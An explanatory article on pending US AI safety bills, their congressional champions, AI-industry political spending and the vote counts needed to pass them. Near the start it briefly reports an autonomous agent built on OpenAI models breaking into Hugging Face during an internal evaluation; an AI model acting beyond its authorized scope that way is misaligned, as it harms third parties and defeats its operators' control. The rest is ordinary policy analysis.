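# Can a few members of Congress pass AI safety laws when industry money is spent against them?

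## The bills, their champions and the money against them

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety legislation places duties on frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. It aims to prevent severe harms such as cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that act outside their operators' control. Typical duties are to test a model for dangerous abilities, let outside auditors check the work, report incidents to the government and keep a working means of shutting the system down. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that one draft's revenue threshold would cover.

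California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. Pressure for a federal law grew that July, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for open AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days later, House members introduced two of the bills described below. By then, investors and executives with large stakes in AI had put tens of millions of dollars into trying to elect a Congress that prefers lighter rules.

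### What the bills would require

Safety advocates set out their minimum demands in a letter to Senate leaders dated September 16, 2026, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed and published. The signatories want the government, not the companies, to set binding standards, and they want mandatory independent audits. They also want a federal floor, meaning national rules that states may exceed, rather than a ceiling, which would forbid stricter state rules. Bills that otherwise look much alike differ on preemption, which is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter.

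The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the broadest of the bills that exist as legal text. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had written an earlier draft with him. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, maintain risk-management plans, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, the bill would preempt much of state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*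 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

The SAFE AI Act would from the start leave states free to go further than federal law. So far it is only an outline, which Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) released on November 19. They are still asking for comments on the text to come. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

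A narrower bill focuses on that last power. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make developers keep the ability to slow or stop their systems. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast points out a gap in the drafting. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and a covered system must be offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach started inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released,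 so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

Two other proposals would have the government check AI models before release. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.) introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk contrasts this with President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, which directs agencies to set up voluntary access to models for up to 30 days and expressly does not authorize licensing or preclearance.

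The older of the two bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), comes from Sens. Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.). It would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for any system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) on request, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company could not release a model without participating, but release would not depend on how the model performed. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

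In the Senate, Mark Warner (D-Va.) leads the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which aims to strengthen federal oversight. His cosponsors are Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill is the only one of the six without a Republican sponsor. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz (R-Texas) objected. Belmore (2026) reports this in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, citing Warner's office.

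There are other proposals besides these six. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators have a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) want an outright ban on "superintelligence", meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities. Hawley has also proposed making companies liable for damage caused by AI agents they design recklessly.

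### The champions and their posts

Championing a bill takes much more time and political capital than voting for it, because a champion recruits cosponsors, negotiates the text and takes the blame. Perhaps fifteen or twenty of the 535 members of Congress do this for AI safety, and several of them are about to rise in rank.

Lieu is the clearest case. House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation on November 18, so he will rank fourth in the party's House leadership when it takes the majority in January 2027. He will join the leaders who set the chamber's agenda, although the Speaker and the majority leader control what reaches the floor. Besides the kill switch bill, he is drafting a second one on testing, auditing and disclosure. Gottheimer is a founding co-chair of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, the House Democrats' main AI panel, and Lieu is also a co-chair.

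Among House Republicans, Obernolte has the technical standing, as a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the previous Congress he co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force with Lieu, according to Broadband Breakfast. Moran and Maloy have each backed a bill with real enforcement powers. In November Moran also became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, alongside Beyer and Rep. George Whitesides (D-Calif.). The caucus is a voluntary group with no power over legislation. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write AI bills and to brief Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

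Senate Democrats will hold more of the formal power. Warner is vice chair of the Intelligence Committee and is in line to chair it when his party takes control. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, could lead it again. That committee received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her own framework, published in October, which includes federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release. John Hickenlooper of Colorado has asked for a select committee on AI and a "day one plan" from his party's leader.

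Hawley is the most prominent Republican champion in the Senate, and an unusual ally for the others. He has declined to say whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and he attacks the AI executives who call for regulation almost as hard as he attacks the technology. "No to them writing the regulations," he said at a September hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Cruz stopped Warner's bill, yet in November he told reporters that he hoped the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

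These lawmakers do not always agree with one another. In June, when Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, Lieu and his fellow commission co-chairs said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Civil society groups and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, criticized the draft's preemption of state law.

### How the money is allowed to flow

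Federal law limits what anyone may give to a candidate. A company's ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects money from employees and shareholders, may give a candidate $5,000 per election. But two court rulings in 2010 removed the ceiling on independent spending, which is money a group spends on advertising, mail or text messages for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that independent spending does not corrupt the candidate it helps, so the government may not ban corporations from it. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to donations and held that the government may not limit what people give to groups that only spend independently.

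These rulings led to the super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofit advocacy groups may also spend on politics, as long as it is not their main activity, but they generally don't have to name their donors publicly. Critics call such spending "dark money". If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings name the nonprofit but not its donors.

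Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors have given such groups over $180 million ahead of the midterms. The center campaigns for tighter limits on political spending and sees the donations as an attempt to buy policy. Its total includes donors who disagree with one another. Anthropic, for example, has funded the side that wants stricter rules.

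### The networks

Leading the Future is the largest group favoring lighter regulation. Its best-known donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has billions of dollars in AI companies, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They and others had put in $50 million by February 2026, when the group planned to spend up to $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Later in the campaign, its funding reached $125 million, according to federal filings reported by Scripps News.

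The group works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, so that each party hears from its own side. Filings linked the network to advertising, texts or mail in 36 House and Senate races. Think Big's most expensive known campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation there. He lost his race for Congress after the group spent over $8 million opposing him. The group also advertises on AI policy through Build American AI, which can keep its donors private because it is a nonprofit.

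Leading the Future says it is not against regulation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that it supports "policymakers who want a smart national regulatory framework for AI", one that creates American jobs and wins the race with China "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers." Obernolte also says he wants a single national standard, and a developer facing different audit rules in several states has an ordinary business reason to agree. Hunt's statement doesn't specify how much a national framework would require or whether states could require more, and the dispute with the safety groups is over these two questions.

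Meta has its own super PACs, which focus on state politics. It announced $20 million for one in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Neither spends on congressional races, but the state laws at stake are the same ones a federal ceiling would override.

The main network on the other side is Public First. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It began with a goal of raising $50 million for candidates who favor stricter oversight, and Carson said that "Leading the Future was the forcing function" for its creation. Scripps News found that Public First Action had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Scripps describes Public First Action as a super PAC, but the Los Angeles Times identifies it as the network's advocacy arm.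 The Times also found it listed as a $50,000 donor to an affiliated super PAC, Defend Our Values, so some of the money on this side may be undisclosed too. Guardrails Alliance also belongs to this camp.

Based on these pre-election figures, the side for lighter rules had roughly a three-to-two money advantage in federal races. The gap is much narrower than the phrase "industry money" suggests, and much of the money on both sides comes from companies the bills would regulate or from their investors and executives.

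### From committee to signature

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee or committees with authority over its subject. The committee chair decides whether it gets a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it forward. Most bills get no further than committee. In the House, majority leaders choose which of the remaining bills reach the floor, where a simple majority is enough to pass them. Eleven pieces of the Obernolte-Trahan package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had received a floor vote by mid-September. The Senate can pass a bill at once if no senator objects. Otherwise, supporters normally need 60 senators for cloture, the vote that ends debate, before a simple majority can pass the bill. Both chambers must agree on identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding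 a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The committee chairs and party leaders who can hold a bill back are its gatekeepers.

Most of the leaders who can block a bill are about to change. In the elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become Speaker. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer, also of New York, as their leader on December 1, and his spokeswoman has promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Trump, who has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, remains president. The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Until then the old one meets in what is called a lame duck session, in which Lieu still hopes to pass his kill switch bill. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors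 have to introduce it again.

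## Counting the votes

A bill cannot pass a recorded final vote if most of the members voting oppose it, so if a majority of Congress opposed AI safety legislation, fifteen or twenty champions could not win on rank or skill alone. They could persuade enough colleagues to change their minds. They could try to pass a bill without a recorded vote, as both chambers do with many uncontroversial bills, but a single objection can block this, as Cruz's did to Warner's bill in September. Or they could add their measure to a larger package that the majority wants for other reasons.

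Opponents of AI regulation nearly won a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 by putting it in a larger bill. Republicans added the ban to their tax and spending bill with little public discussion, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The House passed the bill by a single vote, so the ban cleared that chamber without its backers having to show that a majority wanted the ban itself.

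### The members whose votes decide

If champions try to persuade their colleagues, the voting rules determine which ones they need. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained how in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). If the 100 senators were lined up from the one who wants the most regulation to the one who wants the least, a bill that needed only a simple majority would have to satisfy the senator in the middle. But cloture takes 60 votes, so the bill's supporters have to satisfy the 60th senator. If the president vetoes the bill, they need the 67th senator and the 290th member of the House. Krehbiel calls these members pivots, and in his model their preferences matter more than the average member's.

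A pivotal member compares the bill with current law, which continues if the bill fails. In an invented example, strictness runs from 0 (no duties on developers) to 10 (a government license for every model), and current law is at 2. The middle senator's ideal is 7, the 60th's is 3.5 and the 67th's is 2.5. If each senator votes for whichever option is closer to her ideal, the 60th will accept nothing stricter than 5, and the 67th nothing stricter than 3. A bill at 7 therefore fails despite majority support, because the 60th senator opposes it. A bill at 5 can reach the president's desk, but only a bill at 3 or below can survive his veto.

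Krehbiel wanted to explain why Congress often deadlocks even when one party controls both chambers and the presidency, and why the laws it does pass usually have large bipartisan majorities. In his model, an election can break a deadlock by changing which members cast the deciding votes. Supporters of a Democratic bill needed the thirteenth most sympathetic Republican for cloture in the outgoing Senate, which had 47 Democrats, but need only the fourth in the new one, which has 56. An event like the Hugging Face breach can also break a deadlock, by making current law look worse to members who used to be content with it.

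The model puts every member on a single line, which doesn't suit AI bills very well because they differ both in how strict they are and in how much state law they would override. A Republican who dislikes mandatory audits might accept them in return for a single national standard, but the same trade could lose a Democrat's vote. The model also leaves out party leaders, who can keep a bill from reaching the floor.

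### The arithmetic for January 2027

Democrats will hold 260 House seats and Republicans 173, after a recount in Minnesota gave Democrats one more (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (AP, *Demócrata Jake Johnson gana distrito de Cámara de Representantes federal en Minnesota*). The 56 Democratic senators include two independents who sit with the party (Yeni Safak, *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*).

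The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted. Ten percent of Senate Democrats rounds to six senators, and 20 percent to eleven.

| Vote | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | If 10% of Democrats vote no | If 20% of Democrats vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| House veto override | 290 | 30 | 56 | 82 |
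| Senate veto override | 67 | 11 | 17 | 22 |

House Democrats can lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill without any Republican votes. Senate Democrats start four votes short, so they need four Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who defects. Overriding a veto is much harder. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans. If a fifth of Democrats defected, an override would need half the Republicans in the Senate and nearly half in the House.

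Supporters can ignore the last two rows if President Trump agrees to sign. He said just before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then "probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

Forty-one senators can block cloture, so the 44 Republicans could lose three votes and still stop a bill. After the election, Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future said in a statement carried by NDTV Profit that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," and he urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He is right about the number, though his group has an interest in a bill mild enough to attract such a coalition.

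### What the 99–1 vote showed

Congress has not held a recorded floor vote on a safety bill for frontier developers. The closest vote came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted on the House-passed ban on state AI laws. Cruz had proposed the Senate version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated it down from ten years to five, then offered an amendment to remove it, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1.

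Under the ban, states that kept regulating AI would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband grants, Obsolete reports, and a state that took any of the new money would have risked its share of a $42.5 billion fund. The Trump administration supported the ban, and OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied hard for it, according to The 19th's *States can still pass AI regulations* (2025).

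The 99 votes for the amendment don't show support for a federal safety law, because the amendment left federal law as it was and placed no duty on any developer. A senator who thinks Washington should stay out of AI could vote for it, and so could one who would override state laws only with a federal replacement. Blackburn's own position was close to the second. She said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, neither of which deals with catastrophic risk. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general had also opposed the ban, as had the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives who rarely favor new federal regulation.

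The margin also overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Before the vote, Obsolete calculated that four Republicans could remove the ban if every Democrat joined them. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly signed a letter against it, and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had voiced concerns. Once the ban was headed for defeat, its remaining supporters had little to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

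In Krehbiel's terms, 99 senators preferred current law to a ban on state rules with nothing in its place. They have not had to choose between current law and a federal safety law. But the vote is evidence that most Republican senators were unwilling to defend freeing developers from state rules when they had to vote on that alone, even though the White House and much of the industry wanted it.

A more recent vote involved AI but is even weaker evidence about safety legislation. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and the electricity costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A bill connected with AI can evidently get well past 60 votes, at least when it deals with electricity costs and permits.

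### Who has signed on

Without a direct vote, the best evidence is which members have put their names to bills. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors on November 18, according to Crowell & Moring. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* lists the first five as three Democrats and two Republicans. The AI Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors by late October, ten of them Democrats. Nine of the 12, all Democrats, joined in October, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. One more Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, has joined since Moran helped introduce the bill in July.

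The numbers are smaller in the Senate. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had two cosponsors in April 2026, one from each party, according to The Lobby News' *S. 2938*. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reports that the Republican, Blackburn, joined in March. Warner's bill also has two cosponsors, both Democrats. The American AI Security Act started with one sponsor from each party, and the SAFE AI Act can't have cosponsors until its text is introduced.

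Ten House members also asked the chamber's leaders in a September 15 letter to take up AI legislation immediately. Beyer led the letter, and seven Democrats and three Republicans signed it. They asked for more oversight, security and transparency, and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They made the letter public just as the House was leaving for its election recess. Lieu and Obernolte both signed, agreeing that the House should act, though Lieu had rejected Obernolte's draft as a basis for talks three months earlier.

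The letter, the four House proposals and the published cosponsor lists name 26 different House members, eight of them Republicans. The FRONTIER Act's six later cosponsors could bring the total to 32 at most, or about 7 percent of the House. Even if all six were Republicans who had signed nothing else, the total would include only 14 Republicans, fewer than half of the 30 needed to override a veto if every Democrat voted to do so. In the Senate, Hawley and Blackburn are the only Republicans on the two bills described above. Even if whoever holds their seats in 2027 voted yes, supporters would still need two more votes for cloture.

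These counts of visible support probably understate how many members would vote yes. Both of the leading House bills are less than five months old, and an election took up much of that time. Members also often vote for bills they never cosponsored. But cosponsoring takes little effort, and on a subject with this much publicity, the short lists of cosponsors suggest that most members have not committed to any bill's text. Sponsors will also have to recruit cosponsors again in January.

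### Opposed, undecided or waiting for another bill

Members may be missing from a bill's list of supporters for different reasons. Some would vote against any binding rule. Others have no settled view and will probably follow their party or a colleague who knows the subject. Others want a safety law, but not the one on offer. The bill's champions have to treat these groups differently, because a better explanation may win over an undecided member, while a member who supports a rival bill wants changes to the text.

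The public record contains little outright opposition. Cruz comes closest because he stopped Warner's bill, but a senator who objects to passing one bill without a vote may still support another. He said in November that members of both parties were already talking about AI legislation for the next Congress, according to WFTV. Some candidates whom Leading the Future supported are also hard to count as opponents. NDTV Profit quotes two House Democrats the group helped. Jimmy Panetta of California emphasized American innovation and competitiveness, while Ben McAdams of Utah called for federal guardrails. Neither man committed in his statement to vote for or against a particular bill, and members who oppose regulation may prefer not to say so while voters are worried about AI.

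There is better evidence that members prefer different bills. Democrats agree on the need for guardrails but disagree about licensing, liability and taxation, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Some would go much further than the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, until a list of federal safeguards is in place. He also wants criminal penalties for company employees who disable safety features. A member with those views may consider an audit requirement too weak to support, especially if it comes with limits on state law.

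That is why the table's columns for Democratic defections are realistic. A bill that blocks stricter state rules could easily lose a tenth of Senate Democrats, and it would then need ten Republicans for cloture instead of four. Removing the preemption might bring those Democrats back but drive away the Republicans who supported the bill because it set a national standard.

Members can also show constituents that they are tough on AI without placing any safety duty on American developers, by voting for children's online safety bills or controls on chip exports. National Law Review expects these to have the best chances of passing. Both parties' House leaders have endorsed chip restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

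Bills with a few sponsors from each party have failed before. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that bipartisan bills on deceptive election content, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed when Schumer last led the Senate. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the talks. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame his decision to hold nine forums on AI in private, which left the public with little idea of what was at stake.

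No one has shown that a majority of Congress opposes safety legislation, and in the Congress that begins in January, a majority probably won't. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, and their leaders have promised to act. But cloture requires 60 senators to support the same text, so general agreement that Congress should do something is not enough. Agreement may be broader on some duties than on others. Rep. Sam Liccardo (D-Calif.) told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both large AI developers and safety advocates. A recorded vote on a bill limited to those duties would be better evidence of where Congress stands than anything available so far.

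### The case against the bills

Some members will vote no because they think the bills are bad policy, and their reasons deserve an answer regardless of industry spending.

The argument that persuades many Republicans most is competition with China. According to MeriTalk, Trump said on September 14 that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could benefit China. The American AI Security Act, for example, might make an American developer wait up to 60 days for a government review, while a Chinese rival outside American jurisdiction could release a similar model in the meantime. Such delays could add up over several releases. If American companies fell behind, the country could be less safe, because advanced AI has military and intelligence uses, and the most capable models would come from companies that Congress can't regulate.

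This is a serious objection to mandatory waiting periods and long shutdowns. It is weaker against audits and incident reports, which usually don't have to delay a release. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that they supported slower development, so some AI companies don't believe that every delay would be ruinous. They may still want their competitors to slow down too, and an American law can't guarantee that.

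Opponents also point to the cost of complying with rules that differ by state. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a patchwork that could disrupt innovation at a critical time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). State rules are multiplying. Connecticut passed a bill in May 2026 on AI in employment and consumer services. Illinois lawmakers passed one on the largest models that same month, and in June New York's governor announced that a law on AI in advertising had taken effect, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal floor would leave all of these state rules in place and add another regulator.

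But this is an argument for a federal law that sets a ceiling on state rules, which many who make the argument want. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would partly do this by stopping states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would still let states regulate how businesses use AI and how they protect children. Much of the patchwork of state laws concerns those subjects, so a frontier safety law would neither cause most of the problem nor solve it.

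The worry about smaller firms is that lawyers, auditors and safety staff cost them a larger share of their budgets than they cost large companies. Big developers can absorb the expense and may even benefit if it discourages new competitors. The House bills try to avoid this by exempting most companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The strictest audits start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a handful of companies for this reason.

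Those thresholds protect an ordinary start-up from direct costs, but it could still suffer indirectly. Many small firms build products on models that larger developers let anyone download. A developer can't switch off copies running on other people's computers, so it might stop publishing its models if it faced a strict shutdown duty. The small firms would then have to pay for access or do without.

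Finally, opponents doubt that Congress knows enough to write good rules. Hickok, who supports regulation, told a House committee in 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage the changes AI was bringing. The kill switch bill's definitions, for example, might exclude the breach that prompted it. Such a mistake could last for years, because correcting a law takes another bill and usually another 60 votes in the Senate.

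The sponsors would address this by letting agencies adjust the details. The homeland security secretary would update the kill switch bill's coverage every year, and the Commerce Department would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years. But that gives more power to officials who may not have the expertise either. The commerce secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act would cover even a company's internal use of a model, and anyone who willfully defied an order could face up to ten years in prison. The bill limits final orders to about 90 days, but the secretary could renew them. A senator who doubts the government's technical judgment, or fears that a future administration would use the power against companies it dislikes, would still have a reason to vote no even if the revenue thresholds changed.

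## What the money can do in an election

Outside spending can hurt a safety bill before anyone votes on it, by changing who sits in Congress. A fund can help defeat someone who would have led the bill, or help elect someone who will oppose it. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so losing two or three sympathetic senators could stop a bill. Even a small effect on voters would therefore matter in close races for those seats. Political scientists have tried to measure that effect, which is tiny in most general elections and probably larger in primaries.

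### How many votes a campaign can move

Comparing campaign spending with election results reveals little about the effect of money, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and both sides spend heavily on close races. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts and comparing them with voters it doesn't contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine new ones.

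In a review of the existing studies, campaign contact in the last two months before a general election changed almost no votes. The average effect was 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval -0.29 to 0.55). At that estimate, a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts. On the most optimistic reading of the evidence, it persuades about one in 175.

For their own studies, the researchers worked with a group that sends canvassers door to door. The group recruited voters for online surveys on many subjects, visited them to deliver either a message about a candidate or a placebo, and then surveyed them again. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, these experiments found no measurable effect on how people voted. Bad canvassing doesn't explain this, because the same group had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic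 primary for mayor, measured a week after the visits.

Kalla and Broockman think the difference comes from party labels. In a general election, the ballot shows each candidate's party, and most voters choose on that basis. By autumn they have also heard most of what a campaign could tell them. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose between them, and a leaflet or an ad may be one of the few sources of information voters have.

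One of their experiments, in North Carolina, compared a partisan race with a nonpartisan one in the same visit. Canvassers talked about the races for president and Senate, then left leaflets about two other contests. Support for the group's candidate for governor, whose party was on the ballot, rose by less than 4 points. Support for its candidate in a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race rose by about 9. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the pattern fits the explanation.

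The evidence on primaries is weaker than the Philadelphia result suggests. The average effect across earlier primary studies was 4.5 points, but the confidence interval runs from -1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. The three largest estimates, between 18 and 42 points, all come from a single study. The two most precise were 0.4 points for automated calls and 1.4 points for mail. The evidence is firmer for ballot measures, which also carry no party label, with an average effect of 3.2 points and an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Money probably moves more votes in a primary than in a general election, but researchers can't yet say how many more.

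Ads that run long before a general election can also move voters, but only briefly. In one experiment, television ads for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas raised his support by about five points, and the gain disappeared within a week.

Kalla and Broockman found a possible exception when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side spends heavily to find voters who would object to it. Support for AI regulation is not unusually unpopular in 2026, so a fund that wants to defeat a champion of regulation would do better to attack something else about the candidate, and its ads need not mention AI.

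### Television ads, office by office

Few of those experiments tested television ads. A 2022 study by the political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw examined them in more than 4,500 general election races from 2000 to 2018 by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets. Two such counties in one state can have the same Senate candidates but receive different numbers of ads, because their stations broadcast from different cities. If the counties are otherwise alike, and one votes more Democratic than usual when it gets more Democratic ads, the ads are a likely reason.

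The table shows how much a candidate gained from airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months.

| Office | Gain in vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 |
| U.S. Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| U.S. House | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

An ad has roughly four times as much effect in a House race as in a presidential one, apparently because voters know so little about House candidates. In the surveys the researchers used, nearly half of respondents couldn't place those candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative. Still, going from a huge disadvantage in advertising to a huge advantage moved the result by only about 0.9 points in a House race and 1 point in a Senate race. The researchers estimated that a $2 million advantage in a Senate race would win about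 10,000 votes, enough to decide a very close contest. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can matter when the race is close.

This study covers only general elections, so it has no estimate for a contested House primary, where voters often know little about the candidates and can't use party labels to choose between them. On this evidence, a fund gets the most for its money in a close primary for an open seat. If the seat is also safe for one party, the winner of that party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress. Both AI networks spent most of their campaign money in primaries. According to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter relaying the Intercept's analysis of federal filings, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into a single House race in Manhattan, and then largely stopped spending.

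### The primary in New York's 12th district

Jerry Nadler's retirement opened the seat, which is so heavily Democratic that the primary on June 23, 2026 effectively chose the next member. Alex Bores represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly. He had written the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to assess and plan for the catastrophic risks of their models. Leading the Future named him its first target.

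The group's network spent about $8.2 million against him. His supporters complained that its ads attacked his old job at the data company Palantir and left out the law that had made him a target. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, co-founded Palantir.

Accounts of the spending on his behalf differ mainly because they count different groups. HR NEWS gives $13.2 million for the Public First network, based on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million, which includes other super PACs that favor safety rules. NDTV Profit reports $15 million from Public First alone but doesn't give its source. The safest figure for the network is $13.2 million, because it fits the FEC-based total for the race, while $19 million is the better figure for all the groups on that side.

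By either count, AI-linked groups spent more to elect Bores than to defeat him, but he had no clear lead in outside money overall. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into electing Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. That money and Leading the Future's spending against Bores came to about $18 million in Lasher's favor, compared with $13 million to $19 million for Bores.

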